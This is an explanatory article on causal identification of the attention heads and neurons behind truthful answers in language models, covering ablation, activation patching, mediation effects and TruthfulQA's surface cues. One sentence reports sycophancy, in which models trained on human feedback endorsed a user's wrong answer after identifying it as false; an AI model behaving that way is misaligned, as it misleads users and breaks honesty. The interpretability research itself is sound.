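# Causal identification of the components that drive truthful answers in language models

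## Model components, truthful answers and interventions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. When asked a factual question, it may give a high probability to the true answer or to a falsehood that is common in its training text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find the internal parts that cause truthful answers, rather than parts whose activity is only correlated with them. This is called causal identification. To do it, they change one part while the model is running and measure how much the probability of the true answer changes. A large fall suggests that the part contributed to the true answer on that prompt.

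The question "What is the capital of Australia?" illustrates most of the ideas involved. The correct answer is Canberra. Sydney is a tempting wrong answer because it is larger and better known, and many people mistakenly write that it is the capital.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

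$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is the layer's attention block and MLP is its feed-forward block. (The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector between steps.) Applied from the first layer to the last, it makes the final vector equal to the initial one plus the output of every block along the way. This additive structure is why it makes sense to ask what one part contributed.

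An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the learned operation that determines where a head attends from the one that determines what it transmits. In the Australia question, a head at the last position might place most of its weight on the token "Australia" and move information about the country to that position.

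A feed-forward block works on each position separately and contains many neurons, often thousands. Neuron $j$ has an input vector $k_j$ and an output vector $v_j$. Its activation is a number, $s_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$, where $x$ is the residual stream at that position and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The neuron adds $s_j v_j$ to the stream. Many recent models compute $s_j$ in a slightly more complicated way, but each neuron still adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number. Barez and colleagues write that attention heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often retrieve facts. They also warn that a single neuron frequently responds to several unrelated concepts, so removing a neuron because of its role in one behaviour may disturb others.

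A component is any internal unit that a researcher can intervene on separately, here an attention head or a feed-forward neuron. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A component can raise the logit of "Canberra" directly through its output or indirectly by changing what later components compute, and removing the component affects both routes.

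### Being true, carrying the information, saying it

A language model carries the information that Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia if that information can be recovered from its activations, the numbers that its components produce on a given prompt. The model may still output "Sydney" when it carries this information, and it may output "Canberra" only because of some cue in the wording. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings of a form of sycophancy in which models trained on human feedback went along with a user's wrong answer after first identifying it as false.

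Much of this research uses the benchmark from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. Claims that hold only within a tradition, such as astrology, count as false. An answer is truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement, so "No comment" is truthful even from a model that could have given the right answer under a different prompt. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote that it was hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer in the sense that some prompt would elicit it, given the interpretability research of the time.

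Experiments on components usually measure only how strongly the model favours the true answer, often over a particular false one. This measure can give a different result from Lin and colleagues' definition of truthfulness. For example, if removing a head made a model reply "I don't know" to the Australia question, the probability of "Canberra" would fall, but the answer would still be truthful by their definition.

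### Scoring truthful output

The simplest score is accuracy on two-option questions. Li and colleagues show the model a question with a correct and an incorrect answer, labelled A and B in random order, and instruct it to pick one. Random guessing scores 50% on average. Accuracy is easy to interpret but coarse, because it stays the same when the probability of the correct letter falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but drops when that probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

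Truthful-answer probability, the probability that the model gives to the true answer, registers such shifts. In the same experiments it is the probability of the correct letter, with upper and lower case added together, and Li and colleagues report the proportion of it that disappears after an intervention. Taken alone, this number is ambiguous. Probability may have moved from the true answer to the false one, or the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to reply with a letter at all. Comparing the two answers helps to tell these cases apart, and a common way to do so is the log-probability difference:

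$$\log p(\text{true}) - \log p(\text{false}) = z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{false}}$$

Here $z$ is a logit. The equality holds when each answer is one token, because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.2. The logit difference is $\log 3$, about 1.1. If an ablation halves both probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.1, the difference stays the same because "Canberra" is still three times as likely as "Sydney".

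All of these scores depend on answers that the researcher supplies. Alternatively, the model can write freely and someone can judge the text. Lin and colleagues used human judges and also trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. It predicted the human verdicts with 90–96% accuracy on models absent from its training data. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead gave a second model the correct answer and had it check only whether the free response matched. On mathematics problems with answers that can be checked by rule, they measured agreement with the true grades with a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. A model with 671 billion parameters that judged responses without a reference answer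 reached 0.72. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option on problems they could not solve unaided. Choosing between displayed answers is therefore a different and often easier task than producing one, and a component that matters for choosing A over B may not matter when the model has to produce "Canberra" itself.

### TruthfulQA and its revision

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote them to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model tends to give because they are likely under its training text. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, kept the 437 questions it didn't consistently get right, and then wrote another 380 without testing them. The best model in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a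 human participant. In a sample of 100, an outside checker disagreed with 7% of the reference answers.

TruthfulQA's main task was to write free-text answers. Its original multiple-choice version scored each reference answer separately by how likely the model found it, but many later users showed the model all the options at once and asked it to choose. This allowed a shortcut, because several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. Given "Sydney", "The capital is Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "Canberra", a test-taker could pick the odd one out without reading the question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner [TurnTrout], 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

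The benchmark's creators responded in January 2025 with a binary-choice version, described in the post *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*. It pairs one true answer with one false answer that states the relevant misconception, and keeps the two similar in length and format where possible. It has 790 pairs because 27 of the original questions lack a designated best incorrect answer. Models scored similarly on both versions, though nearly all did somewhat better on the new one. The post concludes that models had probably not made significant use of the shortcut, but it recommends using the binary version from then on.

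The revision did not remove every cue. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the answer options alone, and it picked the true one 83% of the time on questions it had never seen. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) got 68.9% with just a logistic regression on six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Most of the predictive signal came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference is natural, because the right reply to a question built on a misconception is often "No". They released a subset of 476 pairs on which the same features barely separate true answers from false ones.

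Training a classifier to find such cues does not prove that an ordinary language model relies on them when it reads the question. But researchers often use TruthfulQA to select the components they then call truth-related, and this selection can pick up anything that separates true answers from false ones. They could therefore mistake a neuron that responds to negation for one that responds to truth. Namjoo and colleagues found a similar problem in trained classifiers. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full binary set was right only 26.7% of the time on test pairs with the surface cues reversed, well below guessing. Training on the cleaned subset raised this to 45%.

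### Reading a component and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. To probe an attention head for truth, a researcher runs the model on many true and false statements, records the head's output for each, and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. If the probe classifies new statements accurately, the head's output contains information that correlates with whether a statement is true.

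Barez and colleagues give several reasons why a probe's success does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may be detecting a correlated property, as with negation. A very flexible probe may compute the property from other information. Even when the information is present, it may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. One common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare its performance with that on the real ones. This guards against an overly flexible probe, but doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on what the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the component and observing the output.

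Ablation replaces a component's activation to remove its contribution on a given prompt. To test a head that seems to matter for the Australia question, a researcher runs the model once normally and once with the head's output set to zero, then compares the log-probability difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" in the two runs. If the difference falls from 1.1 to −0.4, the model now favours Sydney, so the head's normal output was helping the true answer. However, the head may never output zero in ordinary use, and the rest of the model may behave abnormally when it does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes reducing this risk by replacing the output with the head's average over a dataset, which keeps what the head does on every prompt and removes what is specific to this one. The researcher can also insert the head's output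 from another prompt.

That third option is also activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Usually one prompt is clean, so it produces the behaviour under study, and the other is corrupted, or altered so that it does not. Zhang and colleagues explain the method with the sentence "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model completes with "Seattle". The experimenters add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which makes the probability of "Seattle" collapse. They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which bring the answer back.

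For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the second prompt determines what the experiment tests. Patching in activations from "What is the capital of New Zealand?" shows which components carry information about the country, while patching from a version in which the user first insists that the capital is Sydney shows which components respond to that pressure. Both experiments track the probability of "Canberra", but they may well identify different attention heads.

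Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction instead of replacing them. A researcher might average a layer's activations over true statements, subtract the average over false ones, and add a multiple of the difference while the model answers. Scaling a component's output up or down is another form of steering. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the direction can influence the answer, but this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction without steering. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through unintended pathways.

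Results from these methods have led to three views. The first is that a small set of components supports truthful answers across many subjects, as Li and colleagues argue for what they call truth neurons. The second is that attention heads control whether a model outputs what its activations represent as true, so a model can represent Canberra as Australia's capital and still output "Sydney". The third is that no location is special, because many components carry overlapping information and which ones stand out depends on the prompts and the method.

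## How a component's causal effect is defined over a set of prompts

Ablating an attention head may lower the probability of "Canberra" under one wording of the question about Australia's capital and leave it unchanged under another. To claim that the head supports truthful answers in general, a researcher has to specify which prompts the claim covers and how to combine their results. Researchers take their definitions of this effect from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

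### From drug trials to language models

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, originally 2001), Pearl considers a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that passes through aspirin, one would withhold the drug from a patient but give them the amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. Pearl defines this indirect effect for a single patient and then averages it over a population. An ordinary trial cannot measure it directly, because finding out how much aspirin a patient would take on the drug requires giving them the drug.

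With a language model, researchers can run the same prompt as often as they like and change one thing each time. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this to bring mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. The prompt takes the place of the patient, an edit to the prompt replaces the drug, and a neuron or attention head replaces the aspirin. They studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they ran the nurse prompt with that neuron set to the activation it has on the man prompt.

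*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to facts, using a procedure called causal tracing. The paper, which is the source of the Space Needle experiment, tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts. Adding noise to the subject's tokens cut the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring one attention or feed-forward block had almost no effect, so the researchers restored blocks of one type in about ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, feed-forward blocks then recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks only 1.6.

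### One pair of prompts, then a population

Call the clean prompt $x$ and its corrupted partner $x'$. Let $M(x')$ be the activation that component $M$ takes when the model reads $x'$. Let $Y(x, M(x'))$ be the output measure, for example truthful-answer probability, when the model reads $x$ but the researcher sets $M$ to that activation. The component's effect on this one pair is

$$e_M(x,x') = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, M(x'))$$

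If patching lowers the probability of "Canberra" from 0.80 to 0.50, the effect is 0.30. For a given model and pair, anyone who repeats the runs will get the same number. The population effect is the average over all the pairs that the claim covers:

$$\mu_M = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,e_M(x,x')\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the target the same way, but with the opposite sign. They point out that a component's importance is a random variable that depends on both prompts, not a fixed property of the component. Researchers average over a finite sample of pairs, so their estimates have sampling error.

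The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ depends first on the questions. A head that helps retrieve geographical facts might have a large effect on questions about capitals and none on questions about health myths. An average over all of TruthfulQA weights each category by how many questions Lin and colleagues wrote for it. The mix can matter a lot. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that changing the profession in the prompt to "man" or "woman" had an average effect of 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones, measured as a proportional change in the odds of the two pronouns.

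The choice of $\mathcal{D}$ also includes how the prompts are worded. Vig and colleagues placed each profession in 17 sentence templates. When they filled the templates with "man", the ratio of "he" to "she" ranged from 3 to 55 across them. An experiment that uses only one template estimates the effect for that template, and testing whether the result holds for other wordings requires more templates.

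The corrupted partner also belongs to $\mathcal{D}$, which is why the New Zealand question and the version with user pressure may identify different heads. The strength of the corruption also matters. Meng and colleagues drew noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Much weaker noise barely changed the output, so there was little effect to attribute to any component. However, their main pattern held when they also corrupted the token after the subject. Méloux and colleagues varied the noise in GPT-2 small and found that the set of important connections changed with its strength. They describe this as a change in the experimental question, from "Which components respond to small deviations in the input?" to "Which components respond to large ones?"

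Changing the output measure can change both the size of an effect and the ranking of components. For the nurse prompt, the ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.14 to 13.1, which Vig and colleagues report as a proportional increase of 92.6. The same change raises the share of "he" among the two pronouns from 12% to 93%. Averaging proportional changes gives much more weight to prompts with tiny starting ratios, although Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under several other measures. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a different scale for causal tracing, the percentage of the lost probability that a restoration recovers. Suppose one restoration recovers 0.05 of a lost 0.10 and another recovers 0.20 of a lost 0.60. The second recovers four times as much probability but scores only 33%, compared with 50% for the first.

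Many researchers measure effects on only some of their prompts. Meng and colleagues used only facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly. Vig and colleagues dropped examples in which the prompt edit had a negative effect, then dropped the quarter of the remaining examples with the smallest effects. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, this left 87 of 160 examples for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

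Keeping only correctly answered questions is useful in experiments on truthfulness because the probability of a correct answer such as "Canberra" can't fall much if it is already near zero. But this filter discards the questions on which the model repeats a misconception, and a neuron that pushes the model towards popular falsehoods might have little effect on the remaining ones. The filter also selects different questions for different models, so a comparison between two models needs a common set.

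### Noising, denoising and the interaction between them

There are two ways to patch the same component with the same pair of prompts. Noising puts its corrupted activation into the clean run, and denoising puts its clean activation into the corrupted run. Suppose the clean prompt asks for Australia's capital and the corrupted one adds that the user is sure it is Sydney. Four forward passes through the model give these probabilities for "Canberra":

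| Prompt the model reads | Component's activation | Truthful-answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.80 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0.50 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.30 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0.40 |

Noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE) and denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE). Their difference is the interaction effect (INT):

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x,M(x)) - Y(x,M(x')) = 0.80 - 0.50 = 0.30$$

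$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(x',M(x)) - Y(x',M(x')) = 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = 0.20$$

The head's normal output adds 30 percentage points when the rest of the model processes the plain question, but only 10 when the rest processes the question with pressure. The total effect of changing prompts is $0.80 - 0.30 = 0.50$. This is the sum of PIE (0.10), INT (0.20) and a pure direct effect of 0.20, which is the gain from moving everything except this head from the corrupted state to the clean one. Two researchers could therefore correctly attribute 60% and 20% of the total effect to the same head if they measured it with the rest of the model in different states.

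*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) derives this decomposition for transformers and takes its terms from epidemiology. Earlier papers use these terms differently. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, the paper's PIE is the same as Pearl's natural indirect effect and the "indirect effect" in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. Vig and colleagues inserted an activation from another run into a run on the original prompt. That is noising if the prompt about the nurse counts as clean, so the Vig and Meng papers, which introduced the method to language models, measured different quantities under nearly the same name.

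Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give interaction a fairly intuitive medical meaning by contrasting two kinds of damage. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but in their simplified example the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, so the whole effect is interaction. Radiation can damage the gonads and cause infertility even after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. They argue that researchers should treat interaction as information about the mechanism instead of as a statistical nuisance.

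Logic gates are the simplest cases. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a component C that receives input from A and B. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, A has an NIE of 1, a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1. If either input is enough (an OR gate), noising A has no effect because B is still intact, but denoising A restores the output, so A has an NIE of 0, a PIE of 1 and an INT of −1. In the OR case, a researcher who only noised components one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B mattered.

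The output scale also affects INT. For example, if a head always adds 1 to the log-odds of "Canberra" over "Sydney", and the rest of the model contributes 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, then NIE and PIE are both 1 on the log-odds scale and INT is 0. If these are the only two possible answers, the probabilities of "Canberra", in the order of the table, are 0.95, 0.88, 0.50 and 0.73, which makes NIE 0.07, PIE 0.23 and INT −0.16. This interaction comes entirely from the conversion to probabilities, which flattens changes near 1, so a study that reports an interaction in truthful-answer probability should also report log-odds or log-probability differences.

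### Averages over unlike prompts

Suppose a head has an NIE of +0.30 on half the prompts and −0.20 on the other half. Its average is

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times (-0.20) = 0.05$$

A second head with an NIE of 0.05 on every prompt has the same average. Ablating the second head would lower truthfulness slightly on every question. Ablating the first would lower it by 30 percentage points on some questions and raise it by 20 on others, which might happen if that head moved whatever answer was most common in training text to the output. If the prompts were divided 80/20 instead, the first head's average would be $0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times (-0.20) = 0.20$, four times as large, and the second head's would still be 0.05. The first head would then rank clearly above the second, even though the model is unchanged.

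Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that this kind of variation is common. Much of their work uses indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" and should continue with the name that appears only once. They studied 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had linked to this task. For 22 of them, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean. One head, similar to the example above, had an average NIE of 0.052 on the logit difference between the names, with a 95% margin of error of 0.024 over 1,000 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.4. The average is precise because the sample is large, but it poorly predicts the head's effect on any single prompt.

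Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. This variation is less extreme, and the effects of many of those connections presumably have the same sign on most prompts.

Averages can also obscure where an effect occurs. When Meng and colleagues chose the best run of feed-forward layers separately for each prompt, restoring it raised the correct word's probability to 23.6% on average. The best single location for all prompts raised it to only 15.0%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since choosing the maximum for each prompt always gives a higher figure. But some prompts clearly depart from the average pattern. For a question about Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last token of the name. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis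 Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the averaged calculation and found a less stable pattern than Meng and colleagues had reported, which many individual facts did not follow.

A claim about a component should come with the spread of its effects across prompts, the share of prompts on which the effect is positive, and separate averages for recognisable groups of questions.

### Why the residual stream creates interactions

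Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that interactions follow from the design of the transformer. In the residual stream, a component's output is added to what they call the "bypass", which is everything that got there without passing through the component, such as the output of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. Changing the prompt changes both the component's output and the bypass, but patching replaces only the component's output. Later layers apply nonlinear functions, such as the softmax in attention, to the sum, so the effect of a given change in the component's output can depend on the bypass.

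Their second result describes how large the interaction can be. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for the bypass. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output measure as a function of the residual stream $z$ at the point where the component writes, and let $z'$ be the value of that stream on the corrupted prompt. The four forward passes evaluate $\Psi$ at the four corners of a parallelogram, so

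$$\mathrm{INT} = \Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_M) - \Psi(z'+\delta_B) + \Psi(z')$$

If $\Psi$ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, everything cancels and INT is zero. Otherwise, integrating once along each side of the parallelogram gives

$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

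where $P$ is the parallelogram, $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of $\Psi$ changes from place to place, and $\bar{H}$ is the average of that matrix over $P$. The bound has three factors: how far the prompt change moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the later computation curves. INT is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't move, or if their effects simply add. The bound is only a ceiling, and INT can be small even when all three factors are large. In GPT-2 small, however, Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted activations and found that INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

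They also tested small transformers that the tool Tracr builds directly from computer programs. Researchers use these models to check methods against a known answer. INT was negligible in the models for 99 of 129 programs, because Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. A method that works well on these models may therefore do worse on a trained language model.

To find out how much interactions affect rankings, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by average NIE and by average PIE, then compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or the reverse, and 0.603 for gender bias. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped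 the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced all the names with new ones and repeated none of them. In another task, the model completes text such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible end year. The correlation was 0.513 for this task when the corrupted prompt changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. Correlations were even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

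High agreement between NIE and PIE doesn't mean that either ranking is complete, so these results don't show that researchers should always use very similar prompts. Several heads in the IOI task help to detect that a name occurs twice. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so these heads should behave much the same on each. Under that corruption, four of them, known as induction heads, all rank outside the top 26 by NIE. When the corrupted prompt instead uses new names and repeats none of them, one of the four ranks second.

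### Patching several components at once

Researchers usually rank components one at a time and then ablate the top of the ranking as a group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the group's effect equals the sum of the single effects plus further interactions among the members. If $C$ is the set of components and $Y(C)$ is the output on the clean prompt after the researcher sets all of them to their corrupted activations, then

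$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

Here xINT is a cross-interaction. For two components A and B, it is the amount by which A's NIE changes when B has its corrupted activation, which equals the change in B's NIE when A has its corrupted activation. Suppose each of two heads lowers the probability of "Canberra" by 0.05 on its own and the pair lowers it by 0.40. Their cross-interaction is 0.30, and patching single heads on the clean prompt can't reveal it. Splitting each NIE into PIE and INT doesn't help either, because INT describes one component's relation to the rest of the model under a change of prompt. The number of cross-interactions grows very quickly with the number of components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets with at least two members, so measuring every cross-interaction individually is infeasible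 for a large model.

Measured interactions between components range from small to very large. For attention heads in several versions of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of heads and pairs of feed-forward layers in the same model in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for some pairs and smaller for others. They propose searching for whole sets of components with an optimisation method that can partly patch each component during the search.

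Two components that partly replace each other have a positive cross-interaction. On the year task, ablating the feed-forward block in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowered Vaidvanathan and colleagues' score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Negative cross-interactions can reverse the effect of a group of components. In the IOI experiments, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. Ablating only the other 118 heads reduced the preference by 1.44, so they help when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is ablated, however, they shift the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the preference for the correct name by 1.08. The label "supports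 the correct answer" would therefore fit these heads only when the circuit is intact.

### The backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit in 2023 by ablating groups of heads as well as single ones. They found three name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated all three, other heads took over some of the copying, and they called eight of these heads backup name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used this unusually well-studied circuit to test what INT can show. The table gives the average effects of seven of the heads on the logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the number in brackets is the head's rank among all 144.

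| Head | Role in the circuit | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | −2.28 | +0.29 (12) |
| L10H10 | Backup, resembles a name mover | +0.48 (4) | −0.37 | +0.11 (20) |
| L9H0 | Backup, resembles a name mover | +0.08 (12) | −0.10 | −0.02 (128) |
| L10H2 | Backup, copies both names | +0.13 (11) | −0.07 | +0.05 (29) |
| L5H5 | Induction, helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 (19) | +1.06 | +1.08 (2) |
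| L8H6 | Suppresses the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | +1.24 | +1.21 (1) |
| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.61 (144) | +0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

L9H9 has the largest PIE but ranks only twelfth by NIE because a negative interaction cancels most of its effect. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE and between 15 and 128 by NIE. Keeping only the top 26 heads by NIE would exclude L9H0. Ranking by PIE instead leaves out L8H6, the most important head by NIE, and nearly all the heads that detect repetition. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring the clean activation of one of these heads has little effect while the heads it works with still process the corrupted prompt.

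A negative INT means that a head contributes less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, but it doesn't identify which other heads are responsible. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the NIE of three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers, including L10H10 and L9H0, changed by no more than 0.02. Heads that duplicate the name movers should matter more once the name movers are gone, so duplication doesn't explain the negative INT values of these three. L10H2 does behave like a backup, since its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT is close to zero. Another backup head, L11H2, switched from harming the correct answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). Identifying the heads responsible for a negative INT requires ablating groups, as Wang and colleagues did.

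Positive INT is also ambiguous. Both the heads that detect repetition and the two heads that favour the wrong name have it. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the heads that suppress the repeated name, the detecting heads became less useful and the two harmful heads became less harmful. The detecting heads became less useful because they work in sequence with the suppressing heads. The harmful heads became less harmful because much of their damage occurs only because the suppressing heads are active.

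### Applying the definitions to truthful answers

None of the tasks in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* tests truthfulness. In IOI and subject-verb agreement, the prompt determines the right continuation, whereas a model asked for Australia's capital has to supply the fact that it is Canberra. The correlations, the sizes of the interactions and the roles of particular heads therefore don't carry over to truthful answers. The IOI circuit also has unusually distinct groups of heads, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues caution that INT would be hard to interpret where functions are more diffuse.

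The algebra applies to any output measure, including the probability of a truthful answer. The NIE from a truthfulness experiment includes an interaction whose size and sign are unknown without the denoising pass. Adding that pass requires only moderately more compute. All components share one clean and one corrupted run, and each needs two patched runs instead of one. The bound suggests where interactions could be large. A corrupted prompt that adds a sentence of user pressure will probably move activations further than one that changes a single word, although no result in the paper tests this for truthful answers. Experiments that replace activations with zero or an average cannot measure INT this way, because no corrupted prompt produces the replacement value.

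With well-chosen pairs, the definitions can also help separate rival explanations. If a head controls whether user pressure changes the model's answer, restoring its clean activation on the prompt where the user insists on Sydney should bring "Canberra" back. The same head should have almost no effect when the partner is the plain New Zealand question, because neither prompt contains user pressure. A head that carries the name of the country should show the reverse pattern. If many components carry overlapping information about the answer, each may have a small NIE while groups of them have large positive cross-interactions, so patching one component at a time could miss all of them.

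## The case that a few components support true or false answers

The first view is that a tiny fraction of a model's components help it favour true answers on many subjects. Removing these components should therefore make the model less truthful, while removing random ones should not. Li and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for this view, from six language models. They adapted their method from earlier research on neurons associated with individual facts, and some of the criticism of that research also applies to their work.

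### Neurons for single facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a language model that fills in blanks in text. For "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each feed-forward neuron by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin" and kept those that scored above 20% of the highest score. They repeated this for about nine wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that most wordings shared. This left about four of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the required share of wordings until the average was between two and five.

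Setting these knowledge neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen only for their high activation cut that probability by 1.5%. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts of different kinds.

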